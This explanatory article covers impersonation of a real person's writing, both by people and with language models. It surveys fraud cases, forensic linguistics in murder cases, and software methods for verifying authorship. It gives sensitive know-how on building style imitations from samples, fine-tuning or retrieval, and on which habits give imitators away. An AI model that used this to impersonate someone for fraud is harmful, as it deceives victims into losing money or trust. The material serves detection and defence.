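# AI Impersonation of a Specific Person's Writing: Fraud, Manipulation and Defenses

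## What it takes to write as someone else

AI impersonation of a person's writing means using a large language model to produce text that passes as the work of a particular real person. A large language model, or "model" for short, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. People forged each other's letters long before models existed. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) traces the practice from medieval political forgeries to criminals who sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead the police. Models may make impersonation easier, since anyone with a few samples of a person's writing can now ask a model for more text in the same style.

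Suppose Jo keeps the books for a small building firm, and an impostor emails her in the site manager's name, claiming that the roofing supplier has changed banks and that the $6,400 for last week's delivery needs to go to the new account before three. The email opens "Morning Jo", with no comma, as the manager's emails always do. It has his usual misspelling of "definitely" and a grumble about the scaffolding, which did arrive late. It also comes from his address, and Jo pays.

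Jo had three separate reasons to believe the email. The greeting, the misspelling and the grumbling were all in the site manager's style. The email also showed knowledge he would have, because few people outside the firm would have heard about the scaffolding. And it came through his channel, meaning the account or number that a message is sent from.

These don't always go together. A fraudster can copy someone's manner without knowing any facts about them, or know the facts but write nothing like them. One who has broken into the person's mailbox may need neither. Security researchers call it lateral phishing when a fraudster uses a hijacked account to deceive other people in the same organization. Each part also has its own test. Jo could have phoned the site manager on the number she already had, an out-of-band check that works however good the prose is. Or she could have asked him something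 only he would know. In an experiment reported in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a player chatted by text with a friend and with someone posing as that friend, and had to say which was which. A question about last year's birthday present would have exposed the impostor immediately, so the researchers set a topic and threatened to disqualify anyone who asked personal questions.

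Without such questions, the players relied on wording, typos and emoji, facts that slipped out (one player used terms from her biology degree), and personality. Personality falls between style and knowledge because it affects what people say as well as how they word it. One player, for example, expected a friend to "try to have a funny reply to everything".

### What marks a person's writing

Linguists call the habits of wording, grammar, spelling and punctuation that mark one person's language an idiolect. According to *Using word n-grams to identify authors and idiolects* (Wright, 2017), Bloch coined the word in 1948 for everything a speaker could say in a language. Nobody could ever collect all of that. Forensic linguists, who analyze disputed texts for courts and investigators, make a more usable claim. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) argues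 that every native speaker has their own version of the language, which shows in the ordinary words they tend to choose together.

His best example is the Unabomber, who mailed bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995. After the *Washington Post* printed his 35,000-word manifesto, a man told the FBI that it sounded like his brother, and mentioned the phrase "cool-headed logician". The FBI found similar wording in the brother's papers. A linguist for the defense replied that anyone can use any word, and picked out twelve shared items that might turn up in any argument, among them "clearly", "moreover" and "presumably". The FBI then searched the web for the twelve items. Some 3 million documents contained at least one, but only 69 contained all of them, and every one was a copy of the manifesto. This makes the method look a little better than it is, because a text of 35,000 words has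 far more room for any twelve words than an ordinary web page does. Still, it shows that common words can be rare in combination.

Much of an idiolect lies in choices too small to notice. Writers constantly use function words, the grammatical glue of a sentence ("the", "of", "but", "which"), without paying attention to them. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, explains that this makes them hard to manipulate on purpose. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, describes an experiment in which eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts. Counts of 60 function words identified which of two students had written a text 81.5% of the time, and counts of 50 function words and eight punctuation marks did so 88.1% of the time. Spelling also helps identify a writer ("organisation" or "organization", "because" or "cuz").

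Other habits are easy to see. Wright studied the emails of 176 employees of Enron, the failed American energy company. One of its lawyers, Gerald Nemec, wrote "please review and let's discuss" 23 times in 1,475 emails, usually without the apostrophe, and in 15 cases as the closing line. Twenty colleagues also wrote "please review and" before asking for some kind of response, but the closest any of them came to his wording was "please review and let's talk". Mikros cites the linguist Andrea Nini's explanation that people store chunks of language in memory and reuse them automatically, and that no two people have the same stock because no two have heard and written the same things. Some people are easier to identify this way than others. When Wright used short word sequences to pick an email sample's author from all 176 employees, he succeeded in 87% of tests for one man and 8% for another.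 His earlier article, *Stylistic variation within genre conventions in the Enron email corpus* (Wright, 2013), also found some greetings and sign-offs that remained distinctive when he checked them against 126 Enron authors.

An impersonator therefore has two separate tasks. The greeting, the catchphrase and the misspelling are what Jo notices, and they are easy to copy. Function words are harder to fake, and software can count them even though Jo will never notice them. A message might fool Jo but fail a laboratory test, or the reverse.

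Most people write in more than one style. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues built statistical models of 40,000 authors from Reddit, public mailing lists, Wikipedia and published books in *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026). A single style adequately described 21% of them, while 61% needed two to four styles and 18% needed five or more. People who posted in many Reddit communities were harder to recognize than people who kept to a few. Authors' writing also changed over time, in most cases sharply within two years.

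Genre seems to affect a person's writing style more than topic does. In another experiment that Wang covers, 21 undergraduates wrote on six topics in six genres. Software trained on five of the topics identified the right student 94% of the time on the sixth, but 82% of the time when the genre was new to it. A person's tweets also vary more across phone and desktop than on the phone alone.

Yadav and colleagues found that people replying to messages on public mailing lists kept their own style rather than moving toward that of the person they were answering. That would make the site manager's emails to one colleague a fair guide to his emails to another. The finding is a weak guide to how he writes to his family, because texts to a daughter are very different from messages on a public mailing list. Someone who has only his work emails will probably get the texts wrong.

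Some linguists doubt that idiolect exists in its own right. Wang sets out Jack Grieve's argument that software picks up slight differences in register, the variety of language that goes with a particular situation and purpose. On this view, two columnists on one newspaper write differently because one tells stories and the other explains. The dispute matters less to Jo than to linguists, because an impersonator has to match how one person writes in one setting, whatever the cause.

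The length of a message limits how much of its writer's style it can show. *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (2021) reports consistent individual style in as few as 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But finding consistent style across many writers is much easier than reliably identifying one of them. Wang cites a study that put the minimum for reliable attribution at 2,500 to 5,000 words, depending on the language and kind of text. Coulthard notes that most threatening letters and suicide notes are well under 200 words. A text message asking for money may have twenty, which show so little of a person's idiolect that an imitator can make few mistakes for the recipient to notice.

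### Imitation, impersonation and their neighbors

Imitation is producing text that resembles a particular person's writing, whether or not it deceives anyone. Impersonation is passing off a text as the work of a real person who did not write it. Obfuscation is changing one's own writing so that nobody can trace it to its author.

Some researchers draw these lines differently. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) treats imitation as a kind of obfuscation that makes software attribute a text to a chosen person, and counts that person as the victim. This definition fits a criminal who wants someone else to take the blame, but it fits an admirer imitating a novelist poorly. Obfuscation also has its own literature, called "adversarial stylometry" (stylometry is the measurement of writing style). *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an early finding that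 changing fourteen words in every thousand was enough to reverse a standard method's attribution of the Federalist Papers, a set of eighteenth-century American essays that researchers often use as a test. Gupta and Ishihara note that both techniques have honest uses. Obfuscation can protect a vulnerable writer from someone looking for them, and imitation can help a learner master an unfamiliar genre.

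Three other practices are distinct from these. A parodist imitates openly, usually with exaggeration, and the joke works only if the audience knows that the real author had no part in it. A ghostwriter has the consent of the person whose name goes on the text, and may or may not try to sound like them. A scammer may use someone's name without trying to imitate their writing.

Four short cases show where the definitions hold and where they strain.

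When a secretary drafts a letter in his manager's style and she reads and signs it, she adopts the words as her own, and the recipient is mistaken only about who drafted them. Taken literally, the definition of impersonation would still cover the letter, because she did not write it. If he sends it without her knowledge, it is a forgery. The difference is her consent, which also matters when a manager has a model draft replies from her old emails.

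A writer who publishes a story in Hemingway's style under his own name is imitating Hemingway. If he sells the same pages as a lost Hemingway manuscript, he is impersonating Hemingway. Nobody can tell the two apart from the text alone. This is a problem for AI companies, which see what a user asks for but rarely see what the user does with it.

A fraudster can impersonate someone without imitating their writing. In business email compromise, the fraudster poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to request a payment or data. For example, an employee might get an urgent, confidential and courteous email signed by the chief executive but written in generic office prose. The sender may have used a model to tidy the grammar, but needed no sample of the executive's writing. An employee who has never had an email from the chief executive has no style to compare it with.

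A mother gets a text from an unknown number. The sender says she is her daughter, has dropped her phone in a lake and needs the rent today. If the only personal touch is "hi mom", the sender has just borrowed a role, as in the chief executive's email. If the text is all in lower case, as the daughter's always are, and asks after the dog by its silly name, the sender is also imitating the daughter. The lake story explains the unknown number, but the sender has to use style and personal knowledge to make up for not writing from a number the mother recognizes.

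### How a model picks up a person's style

The easiest method is prompting with samples, in which the user puts some of the person's writing into the request and asks for new text in the same manner. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it writes, so the user has to supply the samples again each time. Gupta and Ishihara expect wrongdoers to favor this method because it is cheap and takes little skill. Its weakness is that models left to themselves tend toward the average of what they learned from, as Mikros notes, and an idiolect consists largely of departures from that average. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), several models given samples of real people's chats wrote replies that were too polished and much too enthusiastic.

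Writing samples give a model facts about a person as well as their style. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) had a model answer interview questions as each of 100 public figures. When the model was given only the person's name, between 7% and 20% of its answers contradicted the person's record, depending on which of three other models judged them. The range fell to between 6% and 12% when it was given 1,000 of the person's past answers. The model already had some information about these well-known people from its training, whereas for a private person such as a site manager it would have only what the user supplied.

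Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's internal weights, here on one person's texts, until the model is most likely to phrase things as that person would. Someone has to collect the texts and run the training, although Shi and colleagues found that 500 examples were enough to match or slightly beat the best of their prompted models. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning captured how a person talks but got more facts wrong than putting examples in the prompt did. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the fine-tuned models also tended to switch topic or opinion mid-conversation.

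Retrieval means looking up relevant passages from the person's past messages and giving them to the model as it writes. Wellyanto and colleagues used retrieval to imitate a member of their team, drawing on an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over roughly a decade. Each time someone wrote in the chat, the system searched the archive for related exchanges and gave them to the model, along with a short autobiography and a description of his personality and style. If a friend brings up a trip, for example, the model can see what he wrote about trips.

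Retrieval is therefore the natural source of knowledge, and most of the evidence supports this. Shi and colleagues had people chat with imitations of someone they knew and rate from 1 to 7 how sure they were that they were talking to a human. Adding a searchable memory to the best fine-tuned model raised its average from 3.50 to 4.17 on topics that called for personal knowledge, such as a favorite vacation, but brought no gain on general topics, such as pineapple on pizza. The groups were small, so the gain on personal topics could partly be luck. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a similar split in another experiment, the Individual Turing Test, where fine-tuning was better at everyday chat style and retrieval was better at the person's opinions and preferences.

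The division is not strict, because the old messages that retrieval finds are also samples of style. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) points out that retrieval determines which samples the model sees but gives it little guidance on what to take from them. A passage with relevant facts may be a poor example of the person's style.

None of these methods lets a model send an email from the site manager's account. Someone who takes over that account can send from it, and also gets years of writing samples and the gossip about the scaffolding. An outsider has only what the person has written in public, which for most people is not much and is probably in the wrong register.

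### What the evidence has to answer

Much depends on how closely models can imitate the writing of an ordinary person, someone with a few hundred emails and no public profile. Software that compares texts might detect an imitation that readers miss. Readers who know the person might detect it too, but in an experiment by Shi and colleagues, such readers mistook the best imitation for their real acquaintance in 44% of chats.

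Fooling someone in a chat is also different from getting them to send money. Jo might have paid just as readily if the email had come from the same address in plain business English. In that case, the stolen account caused the loss and the imitation added nothing. We would need trials that record what people do to find out whether imitation makes a difference, and fraud records to find out how often criminals copy a person's writing style.

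The choice of remedy depends on the answer. If the channel is the main thing that makes a message convincing, a phone call will protect Jo better than any analysis of style. A named-style restriction is a provider's rule that its model must refuse or limit writing in the style of an identified person. Such a rule would hinder the secretary and the Hemingway admirer and might stop the text from the daughter, but it would not stop the email from the chief executive.

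## Court cases and experiments in which people imitated other people

In 1981 police in Sydney arrested a man for killing his wife. They had no body, and he had given them a six-page letter in which she appeared to explain that she was leaving home to live with another man. Eagleson explains in *Linguist for the Prosecution* that the author was almost certainly either the husband or the wife, because the letter was typed on the family typewriter and he insisted that she had written it. The linguist therefore only had to determine which of the two wrote it.

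Much of what forensic linguists knew about imitation before language models comes from cases like this one, in which someone writes as a person who has died. Phones have made this easier, because a killer who has the victim's phone can send messages from it. If he was her husband, uncle or lover, he also knows plenty about her life, but he can still get her writing style wrong.

### Four murders

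Danielle Jones, a 15-year-old from Essex, disappeared in June 2001, but texts kept arriving from her phone. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared the suspect texts with ones she had sent earlier. She usually wrote in lower case, for example, but one suspect message was in capitals. The forensic linguist Tim Grant writes in *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers* that her uncle, Stuart Campbell, was more likely than Danielle to have written the later messages. A jury convicted Campbell of murder in December 2002. Grant says the linguistic evidence played an important role, but English juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so we can't know how much it influenced this one.

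When Jenny Nicholl vanished in 2005, the style of the texts from her phone changed partway through the series. Coulthard compared her earlier messages with those of her former lover, David Hodgson, and found nine ways in which their writing tended to differ. Nicholl wrote "my" and "myself", while Hodgson wrote "me" and "meself", following a common northern English pronunciation. She preferred "im" where he wrote "i am", according to notes to the podcast Writing Wrongs (2025). The disputed texts matched his habits rather than hers, which made him one of a small group of people who could have written them. A jury convicted him in 2008, although police had found no body, and the linguistic evidence survived an appeal.

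Grant, in *TXT 4N6*, respects this work but points out that Coulthard chose the nine features himself. An expert who knows whom the police suspect may unintentionally notice the features that point to that person. Grant tried to reduce that discretion when he worked on the death of Amanda Birks.

Firefighters recovered a woman's body from the attic bedroom of her burning home in Stoke-on-Trent, England, on January 17, 2009. Her husband Christopher said that she had spent the day at home and gone to bed early. Texts from her phone to friends, relatives, employees and Christopher supported his account and mentioned that she would be relaxing with candles. But her lungs held little or no carbon monoxide, which meant that she had stopped breathing before the fire, and the burglar alarm had recorded nobody moving around the house.

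The fire had destroyed Amanda's phone, and Christopher had deleted his sent messages, so police collected both sets from the people who had received them. Grant listed every word form and texting habit he could find in the 407 messages and ended up with 154 features. He dropped any that occurred fewer than ten times, which left 28. Then he put aside everything sent from Amanda's phone on the day of the fire. He kept a feature only if one spouse had used it in at least twice as many of the remaining messages as the other. Eighteen features passed, ten of them typical of Amanda and eight of Christopher. These are some of them, with the number of messages in which each appeared:

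| Habit | Amanda (165 messages) | Christopher (203 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| "t" for "the" | 15 | 1 |
| "ad" for "had" | 13 | 0 |
| "dont" for "don't" | 9 | 0 |
| "dnt" for "don't" | 0 | 8 |
| "wiv" for "with" | 0 | 15 |
| "2" for "to", with no space after it | 0 | 58 |
| Any comma | 5 | 87 |

He went through the 24 disputed messages only after that, one at a time. The first that clearly broke with Amanda's habits reached a friend at 12:39 p.m.: "Am talkin wiv chris, am confused. Ur 2 young 4me. X x". It has a comma, a "wiv", and a "4" joined to the next word. None of the sixteen messages that followed fitted her style entirely, and eleven fitted Christopher's or clashed with hers. Of the other five, two contain none of the eighteen features and three mix the two styles. A couple of the mixed messages contain "dont", which only Amanda had used before. Christopher may have copied it, or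 he may have left out the apostrophe by accident.

Grant concluded only that Christopher was more likely than Amanda to have written the texts. He also searched ten messages from each of 500 other people and found nobody who used Christopher's or Amanda's complete set of features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ten of Christopher's own texts chosen at random would almost never contain all eight of his habits either. He wrote "jst" in only 12 of his 203 messages and "dnt" in 8.

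After the case Grant added a statistic, Jaccard's coefficient, which divides the number of features that two messages share by the number that appear in either. If one message has a comma and "wiv", and another has a comma, "wiv" and "jst", they share two features out of three and score 0.67. Pairs of messages by the same spouse averaged about 0.2, and pairs with one message from each averaged 0.09. Even two texts by the same person had little in common, because a text is too short to show many habits. The disputed messages were significantly less like Amanda's than hers were like each other. Grant found no such gap between the disputed messages and Christopher's, but failing to find a difference in a hundred pairs does not prove that there is none.

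Christopher pleaded guilty to murder and arson on the day his trial was due to start, so no jury ever weighed the texts.

Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in the spring of 2010, days after their wedding, and then traveled the world for 31 months on £70,000 of her money while pretending that she was with him, as Capital FM's *Nottingham Man Admits Killing New Wife* reported. Her family had emails that appeared to come from her. In a Daily Mail story that the NZ Herald reprinted, her sister said that for nearly three years the family had lived "with the illusion that she was alive and happy". Grant and the linguist Jack Grieve analyzed the emails, and Grant wrote a formal report for the court. Jamie pleaded guilty and received a minimum term of thirty years.

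### The Starbuck semicolon

Debbie used a lot of semicolons and Jamie used few. The disputed emails were full of them, so a simple count would have cleared him, as he presumably intended. But Roemling and Grieve (2024), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, explain that the emails had too many semicolons, far more than Debbie had ever used.

The increase in semicolons is suspicious but proves little. Debbie might have gradually started using more, or long emails from abroad might have needed more than her usual notes did. The analysts then looked at how the emails used semicolons within sentences, and that use matched Jamie's.

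Two invented writers show how this can happen. Ann uses semicolons to join complete sentences: "The hostel was full; we slept at the station." Bob rarely uses them, and then only to introduce a list: "We packed light; two shirts, a stove, a map." Bob knows that Ann's emails are full of semicolons, so when he writes as her he puts in dozens, more than she would use. Most of them introduce lists or tack on a fragment, because he still uses semicolons where they feel natural to him.

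An imitator has to notice a habit to copy it, and people mostly notice habits that differ from their own and are visible on the page. Anyone can see a semicolon, but a reader who follows the sentence easily has no reason to think about how the semicolon relates its two parts. Jamie probably overused semicolons for the same reason. He would have remembered his wife's because they were unusual, and things that stand out seem more frequent than they are.

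Features that are missing from someone's writing are even harder to notice. Amanda Birks hardly ever used commas, a habit that a husband probably would not notice. Twelve of the sixteen messages after 12:39 contain at least one. People also miss their own habits when they disguise their writing. Roemling and Grieve describe a ransom note that told the victim's family to leave the money in a "trash kan on the devil strip". The writer spelled harder words correctly, and the misspelling turned out to be a pretense of poor education. But the writer did not disguise "devil strip", a phrase used mainly in Akron, Ohio, and it helped police narrow down their suspects.

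The semicolon finding has one weakness. According to Roemling and Grieve, the analysts turned to grammar after the frequencies gave a confusing result. Grant's own rules, published in 2013, require an analyst to settle the list of features from the known texts and add nothing after opening the disputed ones. Otherwise a determined analyst can keep looking until some feature fits the suspect. I still expect most readers to find this feature convincing, since Jamie's own overuse drew attention to it, but nobody can quantify how convincing it should be.

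### Amateurs who fooled software

Software was easier to deceive than the two linguists who read Starbuck's writing closely. In a study published in 2012, Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt collected ordinary writing from 57 people, then asked them to write one passage hiding their own style and another imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The participants were not professional writers, knew nothing about how the software worked, and spent little time on the task. When they hid their style, the programs did no better than random guessing at identifying who wrote each passage. When they imitated McCarthy, the programs attributed the passage to him up to 67% of the time, depending on the program.

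This seems to contradict the murder cases, where imitators gave themselves away. The difference is partly due to McCarthy's prose, which is so distinctive that an amateur who copies only its obvious features has copied much of it. That would not be true of a site manager's emails. The tasks also differed. A program that must choose the closest match from a fixed list of authors will pick McCarthy if the passage is slightly more like his writing than like anyone else's on the list, whereas Grant and Grieve were comparing a husband with his wife and had undisputed writing from both.

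Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt then tested whether software could detect deceptive writing regardless of who wrote it. They reasoned that people who disguise their style change some features in similar ways, and that software could learn the pattern. Their program separated ordinary passages from disguised or imitative ones with an F-measure of 96.6%, a score that combines the share of deceptive texts caught with the share of accusations that are right. This result is hard to apply to real cases. The ordinary passages had been written earlier for other purposes, while the deceptive ones answered the researchers' prompts, so the program may partly have learned to recognize the assignment. Deceptive texts also made up a large share of the experiment's sample. Among millions of honest emails and only a few deceptive ones, even a small rate of false alarms would produce far more false accusations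 than correct ones.

### Officers who take over an account

Police sometimes have a lawful reason to impersonate someone, as these killers did. An officer investigating the sexual abuse of children online may need to take over a real person's account and continue their conversations without anyone noticing. Grant and Nicci MacLeod, who studied this work, call it identity assumption. Grant works at Aston University, where researchers spent the decade to 2020 studying language to help police fight online sexual crime, according to the university's *Investigative forensic linguistics*.

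In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant summarizes how he and MacLeod divide up what an officer has to match when impersonating someone. The lowest level is structure, which covers spelling, punctuation and grammar. The next levels are meaning, which includes the unusual senses a person gives to words, and interaction, which covers how they open and close a conversation, take turns and control the topic. The last is social behavior, such as how someone leads up to a request. Grant and MacLeod suggest that writers notice the higher levels less, so an impersonator is more likely to reveal their own identity there.

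That makes sense for live chat. An officer can learn a spelling from one old message, but has to read whole conversations to learn how someone steers away from an awkward subject, and then has to do the same within seconds. However, this only suggests where disguises fail, without giving a failure rate. The Starbuck case also complicates it, because his mistake involved a punctuation mark, which is on the lowest level, so how visible a habit is seems to matter more than its level.

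Grant and MacLeod also offer an explanation for why the impersonator's own habits come through. A writer draws on a stock of resources, including their upbringing, age and the groups they have talked with, which both supplies and limits their choices. An officer can borrow a few items from someone else's stock, but the rest of the message has to come from the officer's own.

### What a linguist can tell a court

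The Birks case was easy in some respects, because Grant had about 200 messages from each spouse and the police had given him only two candidates. Many cases offer much less evidence. Grant notes that the criminal texts the German federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words. Some disputed messages, like the Birks text "I can try?", contain nothing to analyze. Language Log's *High-stakes forensic linguistics* reports that the linguist Ron Butters questioned whether there was enough suitable evidence in a lawsuit over emails that a businessman, Paul Ceglia, attributed to Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook.

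Grant thinks it is wrong to rest this work on a strong claim that everyone's language is unique. The dispute about idiolect matters less here because, to decide between Christopher and Amanda, he needed only to show that each wrote fairly consistently and that they differed from each other. His conclusion does depend on one of the two having written the messages. If a third person had sent them, a comparison of husband and wife could still have pointed to the husband. The stability of a person's language is also uncertain. The University of Manchester's Forensic Language Analysis Lab, which takes on impersonation cases, still lists it among the questions it is researching.

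Grant argues that an expert should always weigh two explanations. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claimed author wrote the text than if someone else did. For example, Amanda used a comma in 3% of her messages and Christopher in 43% of his. If Amanda is the claimed author and Christopher the alternative, the ratio for a message containing a comma is 3 to 43, so the comma is about fourteen times more probable if he wrote the message.

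If "someone else" means anyone with a phone, the comma is much weaker evidence, because plenty of people use commas. An analyst also cannot simply multiply the ratios for several features, because one habit often goes with another. Amanda never wrote "wiv" in 165 messages, so a naive calculation would treat a single "wiv" as infinitely strong evidence against her authorship, although she might have written it in her next message. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal criticized a similar calculation for footprints, partly because data on the wider population were missing. Grant doubts that anyone could collect a representative sample of how people text.

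Judges have reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. In the early 1990s defense lawyers used cumulative sum analysis, which plotted sentence lengths and counts of short words as two lines and treated a gap between them as a sign of a second author. The technique helped to convince the Court of Appeal that Tommy McCrossen had been wrongly convicted. Five studies published between 1992 and 1994 then found the technique seriously defective. By 1998 prosecutors in England and Wales had official guidance to avoid all linguistic evidence of authorship, and that guidance was still in force when they relied on Coulthard in the Danielle Jones case.

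American federal courts assess expert evidence under the Daubert standard, from a 1993 Supreme Court decision. A judge may ask whether the expert's theory has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known error rate is, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The linguist Carole Chaski reports that American courts have admitted authorship evidence in some cases, partly admitted it in others, and excluded it in others. In England and Wales, under the rules that Grant described in 2022, a judge had to be satisfied that expert evidence had "a sufficiently reliable scientific basis". Earlier stages of a case may require less. The FBI's comparison of the Unabomber's manifesto with Ted Kaczynski's letters was enough to justify a search warrant, and the search produced much stronger evidence. Clarke and Grant (2024) therefore argue in *Impostors tending towards the wild* that methods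 should be allowed to vary somewhat depending on whether the aim is to find a suspect, obtain a warrant or prove guilt.

The error rate is the hardest of the Daubert questions for a linguist to answer. Coulthard's nine features had never been tried on other pairs of people, and Grant's eighteen would be useless for any couple but the Birkses. Software may score very well on a public benchmark, but the benchmark may consist of blog posts when the case is about text messages. A method that can tell Dickens from Shakespeare by word length may not be able to tell apart two people who have been texting each other for years.

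Grant proposes two kinds of testing. Researchers would first test a written procedure, for a stated type of text and number of suspects, on many cases where they know the answer. The analyst would then hold back some known messages from the people in the case and check whether the procedure assigns them correctly. The analyst would see the disputed text only after that check. This testing doesn't produce an error rate for the individual verdict, and it requires enough known writing to hold some back. But it would show when a method can't distinguish the two people.

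It also limits bias. Grant describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners unknowingly received prints from their own past cases, along with a misleading story about them. They contradicted their earlier judgment in two-thirds of cases. In the Birks case, the police told Grant at the start that they thought the style changed around noon. In *The Starbuck Case* (2022), Grant and Grieve describe splitting the work on the Starbuck emails and restricting which texts reached Grieve, who did the analysis. They say this can reduce the risk of unconscious bias but perhaps never remove it.

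Experts need to be able to explain their results as well as test them. In a 2013 dispute over a will, an English judge disregarded a heavily computational analysis, partly because the expert could not explain how it had produced its result. A juror can check a claim such as "Jamie uses semicolons differently from Debbie" by reading the emails.

These cases and experiments don't show how often human imitators succeed. Linguists see a message only after someone has become suspicious, and in the Birks case the fire, the alarm and the post-mortem had raised suspicion before Grant read any of the messages. Starbuck got the semicolons wrong when imitating his wife, yet he kept up the pretense for almost three years with people who had known her all their lives. Linguists have no case to study when an imitator does better or nobody is looking for the victim.

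## How software judges whether two texts share an author

Grant chose his features by hand for one married couple, and nobody could say how often the same method would be wrong about another. Software makes this error rate easier to measure, because a program can run the same procedure on thousands of pairs of texts whose authors researchers already know. Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether whoever wrote a set of known texts also wrote a disputed one.

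If the fraudster in the site manager's mailbox had kept writing for a month, an investigator might have thirty emails that the manager denies writing and several hundred older ones that he certainly wrote. The investigator would first remove web addresses, signatures and quoted replies from both sets. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, also removed greetings and sign-offs from the Enron emails they used. The same step here would delete the "Morning Jo" that helped convince Jo, so she and the software may judge the same email on different evidence.

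The next step is to hide the topic, because two emails about scaffolding have a lot in common even if different people wrote them. Topic also affects the many programs that count short strings of characters. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which appears in "of the" because of grammar and in "grief therapy" because of the subject. A masking program called POSNoise keeps function words and punctuation and replaces most other words with a label for their part of speech. "I got a new mascara that was impervious to makeup remover" becomes "I got a ADJECTIVE NOUN that was ADJECTIVE to NOUN NOUN". Masking also discards some real evidence, and might replace the manager's misspelling of "definitely" with a label.

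A program then scores how alike the known and disputed texts are. Any two builders' emails will be somewhat alike, so the score means little without a comparison population, which is a collection of similar texts by other people. Calibration converts the score into a measure of how strong the evidence is, and someone then has to decide how to act on it.

### Shared sequences and decoy authors

N-gram tracing is the simplest way to get a score. An n-gram is a run of n items, such as characters or words. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) uses runs of nine characters, including spaces, and compares them with the Simpson coefficient, which is the number of distinct runs two texts share divided by the number in whichever text has fewer. Ignoring masking, "please review" contains five such runs, from "please re" to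 "se review". The phrase "please revise" also contains five, and three are the same, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

Jaccard's coefficient, which Grant used, divides the number of shared runs by the total number of different runs in the two texts. Hundreds of old emails would therefore lower the score simply because they contain many phrases that weren't needed in the disputed ones. The Simpson coefficient avoids this, but it still counts every shared run equally, even one that many colleagues also use.

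The impostors method accounts for common phrases by comparing the disputed text with other people's writing as well. An analyst collects texts by decoy authors and checks whether the disputed text is closer to the claimed author's writing than to any of theirs. A single comparison could favor the claimed author by chance, so the program repeats it many times, each time with a different random selection of features. In the simplest version, the score is the share of rounds in which the claimed author's writing is closest. If the site manager's writing is closest in 21 of 25 rounds, he scores 0.84. A real author's writing should resemble the disputed text in many small ways and stay closest whichever features the program leaves out, while a chance resemblance probably depends on a few of them.

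Zeng and Nini used a version that favors the decoys most similar to the claimed author and records where he ranks among them. This makes the test harder but more informative, because ranking above a hundred people who write nothing like him would prove little.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of decoys. Nini and colleagues cite tests on chat logs in which it was 92% accurate when the decoys were other chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles. Accuracy probably falls because almost any chat message, whoever wrote it, looks more like the claimed author's chats than like an academic article.

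### From a score to the odds

Neither 0.6 nor 0.84 tells a court how strong the evidence is. The likelihood ratio does. With P for probability and a vertical bar for "if", it is:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | the claimed author wrote the text) ÷ P(evidence | someone else wrote it)

To get from there to the probability that he wrote the text, we also need the odds before anyone looked at the language. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, says how to combine them:

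odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the login records and all the other evidence put the odds that the site manager wrote the disputed emails at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The language analysis then gives a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying 1/4 by 20 raises the odds to 5 to 1, or about 83%. If the other evidence had put the odds at 1 to 99, the same ratio would raise them to 20 to 99, or about 17%.

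A likelihood ratio of 20 therefore doesn't mean that the manager is 20 times more likely to be the author than not. Nini and colleagues explain that the expert cannot work out those final odds because they haven't heard the rest of the evidence, and must not state them in court because the judge or jury decides guilt.

### LambdaG

Nini and colleagues built the likelihood ratio into their method, LambdaG. The program first builds a grammar model of the claimed author, a table of how probable each word, punctuation mark or part-of-speech label is after the ones before it. It does this by counting sequences in the author's masked texts, looking back up to nine items within a sentence. It then builds a grammar model from the same number of sentences drawn at random from other people's writing, and repeats this 100 times, though 30 turned out to be enough.

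For each item in the disputed text, the program divides the item's probability under the claimed author's model by its probability under each of the other models. It averages the logarithms of these ratios, then adds up the averages for all the items to get the score.

In an invented example with a single comparison model, a disputed email contains the sentence "So can you pay?", which masking turns into "so can you VERB?"

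| Item | Site manager's model | Other people's model | Ratio | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" at the start | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.70 |
| "can" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| "you" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| VERB | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.10 |
| "?" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.60 |

The logarithms add up to 0.30, which corresponds to a ratio of 2. The manager often starts sentences with "so", which favors him as the author, but he rarely puts a question mark right after the verb, which offsets most of that.

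LambdaG also uses smoothing, which gives a small probability to sequences that an author has never used. This prevents any single item from deciding the result. In the Birks case, one "wiv" could have done so in a naive calculation.

Analysts can also color each word by how much it contributed to the score. The most telling phrases often look ordinary, such as "enough to be" followed by an adverb and a verb. A court could at least examine such a display.

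### Why the raw numbers need correcting

LambdaG's raw scores greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, point out that a score of 4 should mean the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the claimed author wrote the text than if someone else did. Many raw scores lay between 50 and 100, and one was above 3,300, which is more evidence than any email could provide. They suspect the cause is repetition, because the method gives the tenth use of a habit as much weight as the first.

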